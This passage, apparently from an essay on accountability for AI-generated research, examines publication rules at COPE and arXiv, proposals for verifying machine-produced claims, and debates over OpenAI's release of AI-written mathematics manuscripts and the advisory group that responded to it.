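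COPE published a new code of conduct that summer and deliberately left out a separate provision on AI. Its executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explained in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that specific references to AI might have been out of date by publication, and that general principles such as accountability should cover the problem. She also said that when a paper looks suspect, editors decide whether it is reliable, and the author's institution decides whether the author is to blame.

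Research Information reports that arXiv's code of conduct makes everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they were generated. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Such evidence could be a reference to a nonexistent paper or a leftover remark in which the chatbot offers to make changes. After the year, a banned author can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted.

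ArXiv may not be able to apply the ban consistently. One study cited by Times Higher Education found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, pointed out that thousands of such manuscripts will probably reach arXiv every year, and that staff must judge each case and answer appeals. If each of 3,000 cases took two hours, three people would have to work on them full-time for a year. Invented references are also the easiest failure to prove. If a paper had a bad argument but real references, arXiv would not have that evidence that its author had never read it.

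### What an author must do before presenting a claim

The rules make authors responsible but don't specify how much they must check or how well they must understand what they sign. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to be more exact.

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, describe each claim, *g*, by four quantities. *O(g)* is a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the work a machine did. *V(g)* is 1 if people have completed the checking that the claim requires, and 0 if they have not. *P(g)* is 1 if someone presents the claim as scientifically warranted. *R(g)* is the set of identifiable people who take responsibility for presenting it. Their central condition is

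P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅.

On this view, a researcher may present a claim as warranted only if the checking is complete and at least one identifiable person takes responsibility for it. The condition is the same whether a model produced the claim alone or a person worked it out by hand.

Checking a claim does not make it true or oblige anyone to publish it. Stoyanov and Ilieva give the example of a researcher who has finished checking three claims generated by a model. The first is well supported, and she may present it or not. The second lacks support, so she has to either drop it or revise it and check the revised version. Her verdict on the third is mixed, and she may report it if she is open about the uncertainty.

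People who hold this view don't think a signature alone is enough. The researcher must have real control over the work, which means she can ask for more evidence, examine individual steps, have parts redone and reject the result. She must also understand the main chain of evidence and reasoning well enough to defend it. They don't accept peer review as a substitute, because an author who submits unchecked material leaves her own checking to the reviewers.

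The condition is less exact than it looks, mainly because *V(g)* depends on someone deciding which checks a claim requires and when they are complete. In practice that person is the author, who wants to publish. Two honest mathematicians could disagree about whether a month spent checking a long proof is enough. Stoyanov and Ilieva do want researchers to record which sources they inspected, which calculations they repeated and which steps they examined, and an editor can ask for that record.

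The other proposal is about the author rather than the procedure. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) defines authorial warrant as a contributor's ability to understand, justify and defend each claim within their own contribution. The author must be able to do more than approve the final text or simply point to the model's output as proof, but she need not be able to produce the result from scratch. She needs warrant only for her own part of a paper, an idea Mirończuk develops from the philosopher Neil Levy's work on large collaborations.

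Whether using AI for a task puts a claim's warrant at risk depends on what the author does with the result. Mirończuk regards it as routine when a model collects possible references and the researcher assesses each one herself. If she relies on the model's list to determine which studies count as evidence, she has delegated part of her judgment and needs to check it in a way that suits the task. The same search could be harmless in one paper and risky in another, so an editor learns very little from a statement that AI was used to find references.

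Few authors disclose that they used an AI model. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu, who found that about 70% of the journals they examined had policies on AI models, but only about 0.1% of the articles published since 2023 disclosed using one. By early 2025 the share had risen to 0.43%.

Mirończuk suggests questioning an author live, without a model to help her, to find out whether she has warrant. An examiner could ask why she chose this method, what she assumed and where the result might fail. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether this works or is fair, and he would not treat a single conversation as conclusive. A nervous author might do badly on a claim she understands, and a fluent one could hide gaps in her understanding.

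### Thirty findings and time to check five

Suppose a health researcher asks an AI system to look for patterns in a public dataset, and it returns thirty findings, each with a draft paper. Checking one properly takes her a day, and she has five days. Of the five she checks, three hold up and one is wrong. The fifth passes every test she runs, but she cannot explain why the model adjusted the data for income and not for age.

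If a researcher has thirty findings and only enough time in five days to check five of them, COPE's statement would make her fully responsible for whatever she submits, but it wouldn't limit how many papers she submits. ICMJE's guidance would have her check every paper before submission, which rules out the other twenty-five. But a journal's editors receive one paper at a time and can't tell how many findings she had or how long she had to check them. If she sends each paper to a different journal, she may face no consequences until a reader finds a mistake.

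Under Stoyanov and Ilieva's condition, she could present three findings. Nobody has checked the twenty-five, so *V(g)* is 0 for each of them, whether or not she is willing to sign. She cannot present the failed finding in its original form. The one with the unexplained adjustment has to wait, because its checking is incomplete while a question about an important step remains open.

Authorial warrant leads to the same three findings by different reasoning. An examiner who asked her about the income adjustment would discover in a minute that she could not justify it, and even sooner that she had not read the other twenty-five. Under Stoyanov and Ilieva's rule, an editor would ask for a record of the checks, which takes time to read and which a dishonest author could invent. Mirończuk's rule would have the editor ask for a conversation instead, which is harder to fake but uses up an expert's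 time.

Her five checks tell her something about the other twenty-five findings, but not enough. One of the five failed, which suggests that about five of the others are wrong but doesn't show which. Even if all five had passed, she would have learned little. Five findings chosen at random would all pass about one time in three if 20% of the model's findings were wrong (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and about one time in twenty if 45% were wrong.

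If she submits the twenty-five anyway, she saves herself twenty-five days, but reviewers spend fifty, assuming two reviewers for each paper and a day's work for each reviewer. If she holds them back, science loses about twenty findings that are probably correct, at least until someone has time to check them. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the papers she didn't submit.

### Authors who cannot check

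It seems unfair to blame people for not doing what they could not do. Lotz and Wenzel argue that only those who are able to check can bear responsibility, and that people can check AI results only to a very limited extent. An AI agent that searches databases and runs its own code logs its steps, but the log is usually too long for anyone to read. The errors are also becoming harder to spot. Models that search the web invent fewer references, but in roughly a quarter to a half of their citations, the source exists and fits the topic but doesn't support the specific claim. An author can catch this only by reading the source.

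Lotz and Wenzel still conclude that researchers remain responsible, because researchers decide what to delegate and how to review it. For their own article, they had an AI system search the literature and summarise papers, then read every work they cited. They found one-sided assessments and wrong author names in the system's output. Checking this thoroughly was practical for one review article but would not have been for thirty at once.

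Gautam and Choi (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers think aloud while they used AI tools to explore literature and develop research questions. The tools' confident tone made it harder for the researchers to tell which outputs needed the most scrutiny. The study was small, and most participants were doctoral students. But many had learned to do research before these tools were common, so newcomers might find it even harder.

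Holding people in this position responsible may mean blaming them for a system they hardly controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

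A professor who publishes thirty papers without reading them does not fit this description, because she chose to do so and had time to think about it. A doctoral student might fit it if her supervisor sets up an AI agent, tells her to turn its results into papers by the end of the month, and makes her the corresponding author, who has to answer criticism after publication. When someone finds an error, the journal writes to her. She signed the paper, but she chose neither the tool nor the deadline, and she might have lost her position if she had refused.

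If applied properly, the author rules would not single her out. Stoyanov and Ilieva hold that naming someone who lacked real control does not meet their condition, and ICMJE expects everyone who qualifies as an author to be accountable. The supervisor, who directed the work, would also have to answer for it. But people could misapply the rules, because a journal can see whose name is on the paper more easily than who made the decisions. Blaming authors can also distract from what the AI company did or failed to do to make its output checkable.

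Careful authors face a further problem because they build on other people's work. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term "verification debt" for the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a claim, method or result. An unchecked idea creates debt only when someone stops treating it as a guess and uses it to support another claim or decision. Each further use that builds on it makes an error more damaging and harder to trace.

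If a new result depends on five unchecked claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59% (0.9⁵). An author could check every line of her own argument and still publish a result with a 41% chance of depending on a false claim.

Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend keeping a map of which claims depend on which, and stopping at "decision gates", the points where the next stage of research would rely on earlier claims. At each gate, the researchers must check those claims, or an accountable person must explicitly accept leaving some unchecked. A qualified reviewer must examine any claim outside the researchers' field before the research continues. Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that nobody can check everything and that science would stop if people tried. But the proposal leaves a loophole, because a researcher in a hurry can accept unchecked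 claims at every gate.

An author who cannot check a result she needs can make a smaller claim. For decades mathematicians have published theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Such an author vouches only for the step from the assumption to the conclusion, which she can check and defend. Someone who uses the unconfirmed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture from OpenAI's October release could likewise state that her theorem depends on it, so that readers know the proof still needs checking.

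### Declining to publish

The reply to the charge of unfairness is that people who cannot check a claim only have a duty not to present it as established. Similarly, a driver in thick fog can be obliged to stop when she cannot see the road. An author who lacks the time or expertise to check a claim can hold it back, find a colleague who can check it, or share it openly as a guess. For the health researcher, this means withholding twenty-five findings, which she can always do.

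The reply is convincing when the author is free to wait and nobody loses much by it. But academics often lose by waiting, because scientists usually give credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first, and in some fields merely posting a paper brings a reward. Richardson told Times Higher Education that in computer science a complete paper on arXiv can be a "status-conferring accomplishment" in itself. AI may also shorten the time an author has, since two people who give similar models the same problem may get an answer in the same week. OpenAI and Anthropic published their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

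Competition can lead researchers to publish claims unchecked even when everyone accepts a duty to check them first. Suppose two researchers each have the same AI-generated proof, which has an 80% chance of being correct. Publishing a correct proof earns 10 points of credit, and publishing a wrong one loses 15. If both check first, they will discover any error and are equally likely to finish first, so each can expect 4 points. If one posts immediately while the other checks, the one who posts can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 points and the other gets nothing. If both post immediately, they share the credit, and each can expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1 point.

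| Her expected points | Her rival checks first | Her rival posts immediately |
|---|---|---|
| She checks first | 4 | 0 |
| She posts immediately | 5 | 1 |

Each of them gains a point by posting immediately, whatever the other does. So they both post and can expect 1 point each, when they would have had 4 each if both had checked. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the credit for being first outweighs the risk of being wrong.

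A heavier penalty can remove the temptation. In this example, checking becomes the better choice once the penalty for publishing a wrong proof exceeds 20 points. That threshold applies only if readers catch every error. If they catch only one in four, the penalty has to exceed 80 points. Richardson sees this weakness in arXiv's ban, because authors have little reason to change if they are unlikely to be punished. A growing backlog makes the problem worse, since the fewer papers people check, the safer it is for authors to publish without checking their own work.

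In a passage on choosing tools, the Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to consider whether their values are worth a delay in getting results. Many will agree, but those who wait can lose credit to those who don't. Unlike a single author who declines to publish, journals and hiring committees could change this by giving credit only to people who can explain and defend their results. Mirończuk's questioning would then be a condition of getting credit.

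The duty to hold back is also useless when no author has accepted it. Anyone can post a machine-written proof on a website under a false name or no name. Journals can retract what they publish, and Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE now tells them to do so if they cannot verify who wrote an article or if there are serious concerns about accountability. But editors cannot retract a blog post, and an arXiv ban does not affect someone who does not use arXiv.

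In Stoyanov and Ilieva's notation, *R(g)* is then empty, so nobody should be presenting the claim as warranted. But the claim is already public, and readers who find it plausible may start to build on it. A company's release can raise a similar problem even when everyone knows its source. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe OpenAI's October release as a case where production exceeded the scientific community's ability to assign responsibility. OpenAI called the 722 manuscripts raw research data, which is less than vouching for each one, and no individual could have defended them all. But the company decided to publish them and chose what to release with them to help others check.

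## The view that whoever releases AI output must make it checkable

A company that publishes proofs nobody has understood leaves others to check them. People who hold the releaser responsible usually begin with the costs. OpenAI probably spent a few hundred dollars on computing for a typical result in its October release. If an expert then takes forty hours to evaluate the result, at $100 an hour, she does $4,000 worth of work that the company does not pay for. The company still gets the publicity, which matters to a business that, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, is trying to justify a valuation above $1 trillion. It therefore has good reason to release many results, however long each one takes to check. On this view, the company should either bear the cost of checking or release less.

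A doctoral student who has spent two years on a problem cannot ignore a claimed solution to it, so it is no answer to say that nobody has to read the manuscripts. She has to find out whether the solution is right before she knows whether she still has a thesis. Mathematicians may also bear other burdens that OpenAI does not. *AI causes uproar in mathematics*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Bryna Kra of Northwestern University worries the company has made mathematicians more secretive about their research.

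Whoever releases the output can also do some of the work with less effort than anyone else. If a manuscript uses odd terminology, fifty readers may each spend an hour working out what it means. The company releasing it could have its model rewrite the manuscript once, before anyone reads it.

The argument has a weakness, because the company receives only some of the benefits of a release, just as it pays only some of the costs. Suppose a result costs $500 to produce and $4,000 to check, and brings the company $1,000 in publicity. If the result is worth $3,000 to science, the company gains $500 by releasing it and everyone else loses $1,000. Making the company pay for the checking would prevent this, but it would also prevent the release of a result worth $10,000 to science if the company had to spend the same $4,500 to get $1,000 of publicity. A more sensible rule would require the releaser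 to do the work it can do cheaply and contribute to the rest.

### The advisory group

Nine mathematicians tried to turn this view into rules in September 2026. They formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose members include Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI had approached some of the members about setting up an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to create an independent group instead. OpenAI had claimed that month to have solved more than 100 open problems, but had not said which ones. The group's first task was to advise on how to release the results.

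AGMAI's members advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. They accept no payment and publish their recommendations. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. They have no power over any company's decisions, and AGMAI states that responsibility for those decisions stays with the company.

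### What the group recommended

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on September 29, opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, which other scientists cannot use. The rest is advice for companies that continue. Capucci (2026), a mathematician who welcomed the document, also noted its point that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. Such access would also ease the checking problem, since mathematicians who ask a model their own questions are presumably willing to read the answers.

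The group restates the norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated paper should post it as a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as she would with any other paper. AGMAI does not insist on this norm for results that nobody understands yet. A company may publish such results, but it must take responsibility for ensuring that people come to understand them, and it should help pay for that work. The group wants mathematicians to direct the work, even when the company produced the results.

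Before writing its advice, the group asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received over 600 replies. It reports that a "clear plurality", which could be less than half, supported the recommendations. The respondents were self-selected, and the survey asked about one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without details. The replies are good evidence that many mathematicians wanted the details, but weaker evidence about what the whole profession would accept as a permanent rule.

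For results that nobody understands, the group first asks the company to search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the ideas independently. The group also asks the company to have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a readable introduction and precise statements. AGMAI accepts that models may not do this as well as a good mathematician, but still expects the company to try.

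The company should promptly deposit the results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, where each paper has a permanent identifier and readers can see every later change. For each result, it should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. The prompts matter for assigning credit because they show how much a person told the model before it found the proof.

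AGMAI says companies should formalise proofs as far as possible. If this would cause an unacceptable delay, they can publish first and state clearly what they have and haven't formalised. AGMAI also suggests data that link each part of the written proof to the matching part of the code. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows why such links would help. After the Cambridge team found that the code and the paper did not match, OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs, according to the Hindustan Times. Readers had been treating the code as a reason to study the paper, which may contain a different proof.

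A company that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and report how many similarly difficult ones its models failed to solve. It should also fund efforts to understand the results, in proportion to their importance and complexity. Existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money, so that neither the company nor AGMAI chooses which mathematicians to support.

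### What OpenAI did on October 6

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on the group's advice. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company did not disclose the model's name or the prompts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes the repository's contents. The table compares the two sets of practices.

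| What the group asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The model's name | Only a description, "internal frontier model" |
| The prompts | None |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for 10 of the 372 groups of results |
| Time and computing cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| The number of failures on problems of comparable difficulty | The total number of problems posed, about 4,000 |
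| Formal proofs as far as possible, with their status stated | Formal proofs for between a third and 42% of the groups, with more promised |
| A repository outside the company's control | The company's own repository on GitHub |
| A public record of changes | Corrections as new versions, with the old ones still public |
| Funding for human understanding | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

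OpenAI gave averages and totals for most of the items that the group wanted reported for each result. These figures describe the release as a whole, but they don't much help someone deciding whether to spend a month checking one manuscript. If she knew that the model had needed fifty hours for this proof, or that someone had prompted it with a particular idea, she would have a better sense of where to look for errors.

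Subtracting 372 from the total of 4,000 problems also doesn't give the number of failures. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved some of the unpublished problems too. If most of the 4,000 were much easier than the published ones, the model's success rate on hard problems would be lower than the overall figure suggests.

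OpenAI fell furthest short on the quality of the manuscripts. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers who spoke to The Verge found nonsensical explanations and formulas, as well as results that other people had already proved. OpenAI committed to better citations and exposition in future releases, which amounts to admitting that these could have been better. Yet the group had said that companies could easily make such improvements with their own models.

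Later in October, the company made its funding more specific, announcing $5 million for the Simons Foundation to support researchers who check and study AI results, according to Inc. Russia. Funding the work through a separate foundation is close to what the group had asked for. If experts need forty hours to check each of the 372 groups in the release, the money would pay them about $336 an hour, or about $67 if they need two hundred hours each. The sum is large enough to make a real difference, but it won't free up two hundred hours this term for a professor with two courses to teach.

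### OpenAI's case for releasing the manuscripts as they were

OpenAI presented the release as a contribution to openness. It had published the results, many formal proofs and more about its methods than it had to. An unchecked proof may help someone long before anyone has polished it, and a mathematician working on the same problem would rather hear about it now. Keeping hundreds of probable theorems private until the company had refereed them all would have served mathematics poorly.

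The company calls the manuscripts raw research data, which supports this case because people don't expect raw data to be free of errors. But a manuscript with a theorem and a proof already contains a conclusion, unlike raw data such as a table of temperatures, and it takes just as long to check whatever the company calls it.

OpenAI's quick corrections are a better argument in its favor. It acted on the first errors within a day, kept the old versions and recorded what it had changed. Few journals correct a paper that fast. But Tom's Hardware concludes that the company can't have checked the results in much detail before releasing them. If OpenAI's own audit did find the sign error, as the company says, waiting one more day would have spared readers three invalid manuscripts.

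OpenAI rejected the group's first request outright. It argues that it has to keep testing its internal models on mathematics to develop powerful tools for scientists. It also said it was working to release the model responsibly. Testing alone does not burden anyone else, so the company could keep testing and publish fewer of the answers.

That solution would satisfy the cost argument, but it conflicts with another of the group's principles, that companies should release significant results as soon as possible. Once a company knows that a problem is solved, everyone else working on it may be wasting effort. If twenty people are working on a problem full-time, a delay of 37 days could waste about two years of their combined work. Releasing less therefore helps only if the company also leaves the problem alone, or if the result matters to almost nobody. This may be why AGMAI asks companies to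 stop the tests rather than withhold the answers.

### The experts appointed for the October 26 results

For its next three results, OpenAI instead asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the results, according to its announcement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*. The company left researchers to explain the mathematical proof by themselves but formed a group of experts for each of the other two results. Only the physics group got to decide when to release the material.

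The company said it would not seek academic credit for the discoveries, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Members of the groups would get credit for their own explanations and would have to make sure that the AI-generated results properly credited earlier researchers. After the disputes over citations in August and September, it was sensible to give this job to people who knew the literature, but AGMAI had asked companies to do it themselves before releasing anything.

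The computer science group consisted of Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Impagliazzo and Paturi had helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, and few people would be better qualified than these three to judge a claimed disproof of it. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version immediately because the group asked it to. The group also wrote an open letter inviting colleagues to discuss rules for early access and conflicts of interest, credit for people who check and explain AI results, and support for students.

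The Nobel laureate David Gross led the physics group, with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. This group was also well qualified, since Jaffe had written the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem with Witten. But its members kept the proof private and said that before releasing it they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" (quoted in the Hindustan Times).

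AGMAI had advised against such arrangements on October 25, the day before the announcement. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* summarises its warnings that early access for selected people is unequal, that companies can be biased in choosing them, and that a company may use their reputations to make its claims more credible. The credit arrangement makes the inequality worse, because people who see a proof a month early also get a month's start on the papers explaining it. OpenAI acknowledged that limited access could disadvantage other researchers. On October 26 AGMAI called on the company to publish the physics proofs immediately and said there was no scientific reason to wait.

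### Whether the Yang–Mills proof should have stayed private

OpenAI's model produced the written Yang–Mills proof on September 9, according to the company's statement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The company finished the formal version on October 16, ten days before the announcement. The public waited 77 days for the manuscript. OpenAI was responsible for the first 47 days, and the committee for most or all of the other 30.

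Letting a few people check first is reasonable because it could save time. If a hundred physicists each spent twenty hours on a long proof before finding that it failed, they would lose 2,000 hours. Five people working forty hours each might find the same fault in 200. The committee compared its role to that of arXiv's moderators, who look at papers before posting them.

A commenter on *The Shepherds Release the Flock* answered that arXiv's moderators do not post an extraordinary title and abstract while holding back the paper. The comparison would work if OpenAI had also kept quiet. Once the company had announced the theorem, people would spend time on it anyway, and without the proof they could only speculate. Holding back the proof also saved fewer hours than in the example, because a formal version already existed and made a fatal error in the logic unlikely. The main remaining question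 was whether the formal theorem matched the intended result, and outsiders with the code could have helped answer it.

The committee's reason also explains only part of the delay. Its members were satisfied with the pure theory by November 10, when they released about a million lines of Lean code, but they withheld the manuscript for another fifteen days. Mint noted at the time that nobody had explained why. They may have hesitated because the manuscript also covers quantum chromodynamics and a further theory, which they had not finished assessing. But they could have released it in October with the same "unassessed" label they eventually used.

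This case for secrecy looks even weaker when compared with what the computer science group did. Its members had the same kind of claim from the same company on the same day, and they chose to check it in public. Readers could look for mistakes while they waited for the experts' explanations, then use those explanations when they appeared.

However, publishing everything is not enough to make a proof checkable. Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman have openly posted their own work on Yang–Mills theory, in which they claim an existence proof in four dimensions. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* calls the work useless in its present form, which is tens of thousands of unchecked pages. Hardly anyone will search that many pages for errors, even though they are public.

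### Advisers without authority

Before AGMAI had given any advice, Hairer conceded the main objection to it, that companies could ignore the group or use its statements for publicity. He joined anyway because he thought that mathematicians who refused to say how to do better could hardly complain about the results. Refusing would also have let OpenAI portray them as out of touch.

Both things he feared have happened to some extent. OpenAI ignored the request to stop testing and withheld the prompts. On the day of the October release, Engadget described the breakthroughs as "confirmed by" OpenAI's new advisory group. The group had not confirmed them. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, it stressed that taking part did not validate the results and called publication only a first step towards understanding them. But readers of a short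 news item would probably remember that eminent mathematicians were involved.

Working unpaid protects the members from one conflict of interest, but if nine leading mathematicians spend weeks telling a rich company how to cite papers, the company has again got valuable work for free. Jérôme Buzzi pointed out in a comment on Hairer's post that AI companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had cared. He suggested that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves.

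Still, the advice has probably had some effect. OpenAI published the number of problems it had attempted, a procedure for corrections and some summaries of the model's reasoning. These all resemble items on AGMAI's list, though it's impossible to know what the company would have done without the advice. The physics committee released its material after what it called "a good deal of controversy", which included AGMAI's public call. So advisers can embarrass a company or a committee into disclosing more, at least when the company wants mathematicians to think well of it. They have much less influence over whether the company runs its tests at all.

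Some critics want scientists to withdraw. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* called on the physicists to say publicly that OpenAI's press release was misleading, publish every document they held and disband. This would stop the company from relying on their reputations. It would also remove five people who know the subject well from work on the material, although they could still criticise it from outside.

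Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) instead calls for sustained partnerships with industry, guided by mathematicians. The recommendation came from thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard on October 22 and 23. Those who work in industry would be expected to favour such partnerships. But the two positions can be combined, because a scientist can refuse private access and still advise a company publicly. AGMAI recommends roughly this.

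### The cost of slower release

Making output checkable takes time, which can delay valuable results. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said one of the October proofs would have earned a human an "instant Fields Medal". If a rule had delayed that proof by a year, it would have been a loss for mathematics.

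The delays so far have been much shorter. Formalisation took OpenAI 17 hours for Navier–Stokes and at most 37 days for Yang–Mills. Publishing the prompts and the model's name would take almost no time. A literature search and a rewrite by the model might take hours or days for each manuscript, although people would still need to look over the results for several hundred manuscripts. AGMAI's advice also lets a company publish before formalising if it says so. The objection is therefore weak against most of what the group requested, though it is strong against a rule that people must understand everything first.

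By early December 2026, the physics committee had still not published a complete assessment of anything beyond pure Yang–Mills theory, while OpenAI had continued to announce results. There appears to be no public report that OpenAI has since disclosed the prompts for the October manuscripts, and AGMAI's recommendations remain voluntary. As *The Shepherds Release the Flock* points out, no physicist has put their name to the 1,147 pages. The committee hasn't endorsed them either, so only OpenAI, as a company, is responsible for any mistakes.

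## The view that responsibility belongs to the scientific community

Many ordinary scientific papers have no author who could answer for everything in them. In a medical trial run at a dozen hospitals, the statistician may know little about the disease, and the doctors may not be able to follow the statistics. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, argues that often nobody, not even the lead author, can vouch for the whole of such a paper. Some fields also depend on computer models that people have altered for so long that nobody can now answer for how they work.

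If no individual can take responsibility, perhaps the scientific community has to. On this view, AI has made an old problem worse. As Hardwig observed, scientists already rely on colleagues whose work they cannot check. This is reasonable because institutions train researchers, review papers and investigate fraud. The community also knows things that no single author or company does. For example, specialists in two fields recognised the uncredited ideas in OpenAI's August papers.

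Levy responds to COPE's rule that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. He agrees that it cannot, but points out that many people whom journals list as authors cannot either. He considers a weaker reading of ICMJE's criteria, under which an author only has to be able to ensure that questions about the paper are investigated. That standard is too low, because a research coordinator who had no part in the work could meet it.

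Levy sees three possible solutions. First, journals could drop accountability as a condition of authorship and list everyone who made a substantial intellectual contribution, and some AI systems may already qualify. Second, they could apply the condition strictly, so that only people who understand the overall argument and enough of each part to vouch for it count as authors. Many important papers would then have no author, and Levy suggests that accountability may have to rest with the scientific community as a whole. Third, they could hold each author accountable only for her own contribution, which would change current practice least. Mirończuk's idea of authorial warrant builds on this third option.

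If authors are accountable only for their own parts of a paper, nobody is accountable for how the parts fit together. A laboratory might record doses in milligrams and the statistician might read them as micrograms. Each may have worked carefully, but the doses in the paper will be wrong by a factor of a thousand. When a model does the analysis, a person has to be accountable for that part because the model cannot be, and that person may not know how the model reached its results.

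### Whether scientists can trust a system nobody fully understands

Koskinen argues that philosophers' accounts of trust in science do not cover this situation. Her argument has six steps:

1. Scientists depend on work by colleagues that they cannot check, often because they lack the expertise.
2. They can accept this only if they can trust those colleagues. Peer review and good records reduce the need for trust but cannot remove it.
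3. Only someone who can take responsibility for their actions can deserve this kind of trust.
4. Scientists may use an instrument they do not understand if someone they trust does understand it and takes responsibility for it. A person who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers and builders, not the bridge.
5. Many AI systems carry out computations so fast and complex that no human can fully grasp how they reach their results. This includes the people who built them.
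6. When scientists rely on such a system, therefore, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it, and they have nobody to trust in its place.

An obvious reply is that scientists can test the system. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people may rely on an opaque computer simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen thinks their account accurately describes what scientists do, but that it justifies reliance and not trust. Her example is a small printed patch of jumbled colours that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch is in a picture, the classifier reports a toaster, whatever else the picture shows. A scientist will probably notice if the system labels a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake.

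Koskinen accepts that opacity does no harm when a system only suggests an idea and people justify it separately. A written mathematical proof meets this condition because it is a public justification, and anyone competent can check its steps without knowing how the model found them. The 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills theory are hard to evaluate mainly because they are long and difficult, not because the model's workings are hidden. Her argument is stronger when the system's output is the evidence, as when a classifier sorts biopsy images. It would also apply to an AI-written peer review if an editor accepted the verdict without checking the reasons.

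The philosopher Uwe Peters replied to Koskinen that developers can be responsible for opaque systems and that some uncertainty is normal in science. Experience with medicines supports him. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but they could still blame a manufacturer who sold contaminated tablets. The developer of an AI system can likewise test it, publish its error rate and warn people against unsuitable uses. If that is enough for responsibility, Koskinen's fourth step demands too much by requiring someone to understand the instrument fully.

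Peters seems to be right about this, but his reply solves only part of the problem. If a developer correctly reports that a classifier gets 2% of images wrong, a scientist with 5,000 images knows that about a hundred of her results are wrong, but not which ones. The errors may hardly matter if she only wants an average, but they matter a great deal to a patient whose biopsy is among the hundred.

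AI may also make laboratories' mistakes more alike. Fifty laboratories that classify images by eye will make different errors, some of which cancel out. If all fifty use the same classifier, they may all make the same error, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The developer can't rule this out, because laboratories may use the system on images unlike the ones it was tested on. Somebody who knows the field has to test the system for each new use. Koskinen's question of whom to trust then becomes the practical one of who runs these tests and who pays for them.

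### What arXiv does

The scientific community can investigate a paper or ban an author only through particular institutions. arXiv has changed its rules more visibly than the others. Its volunteer moderators decide whether a submission is scholarly enough to post, though they do not referee it. Because of AI, they now have far more submissions to review.

In October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. *Toward an Engineering of Science* (Ma, 2026) attributes the change to how quickly AI can write papers with no new results. In January 2026, arXiv began to require first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. Until then, according to Jones (2026), an email address from a reputable academic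 or research institution had been enough.

The one-year ban for unchecked AI output followed in May. A moderator must first flag the paper, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal (ETV Bharat (2026)). arXiv justifies the heavy penalty by saying that if authors did not check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData (2026)). That inference is reasonable for a paper with one author, but on a paper with five, one author may have added an invented reference to the other four's careful work.

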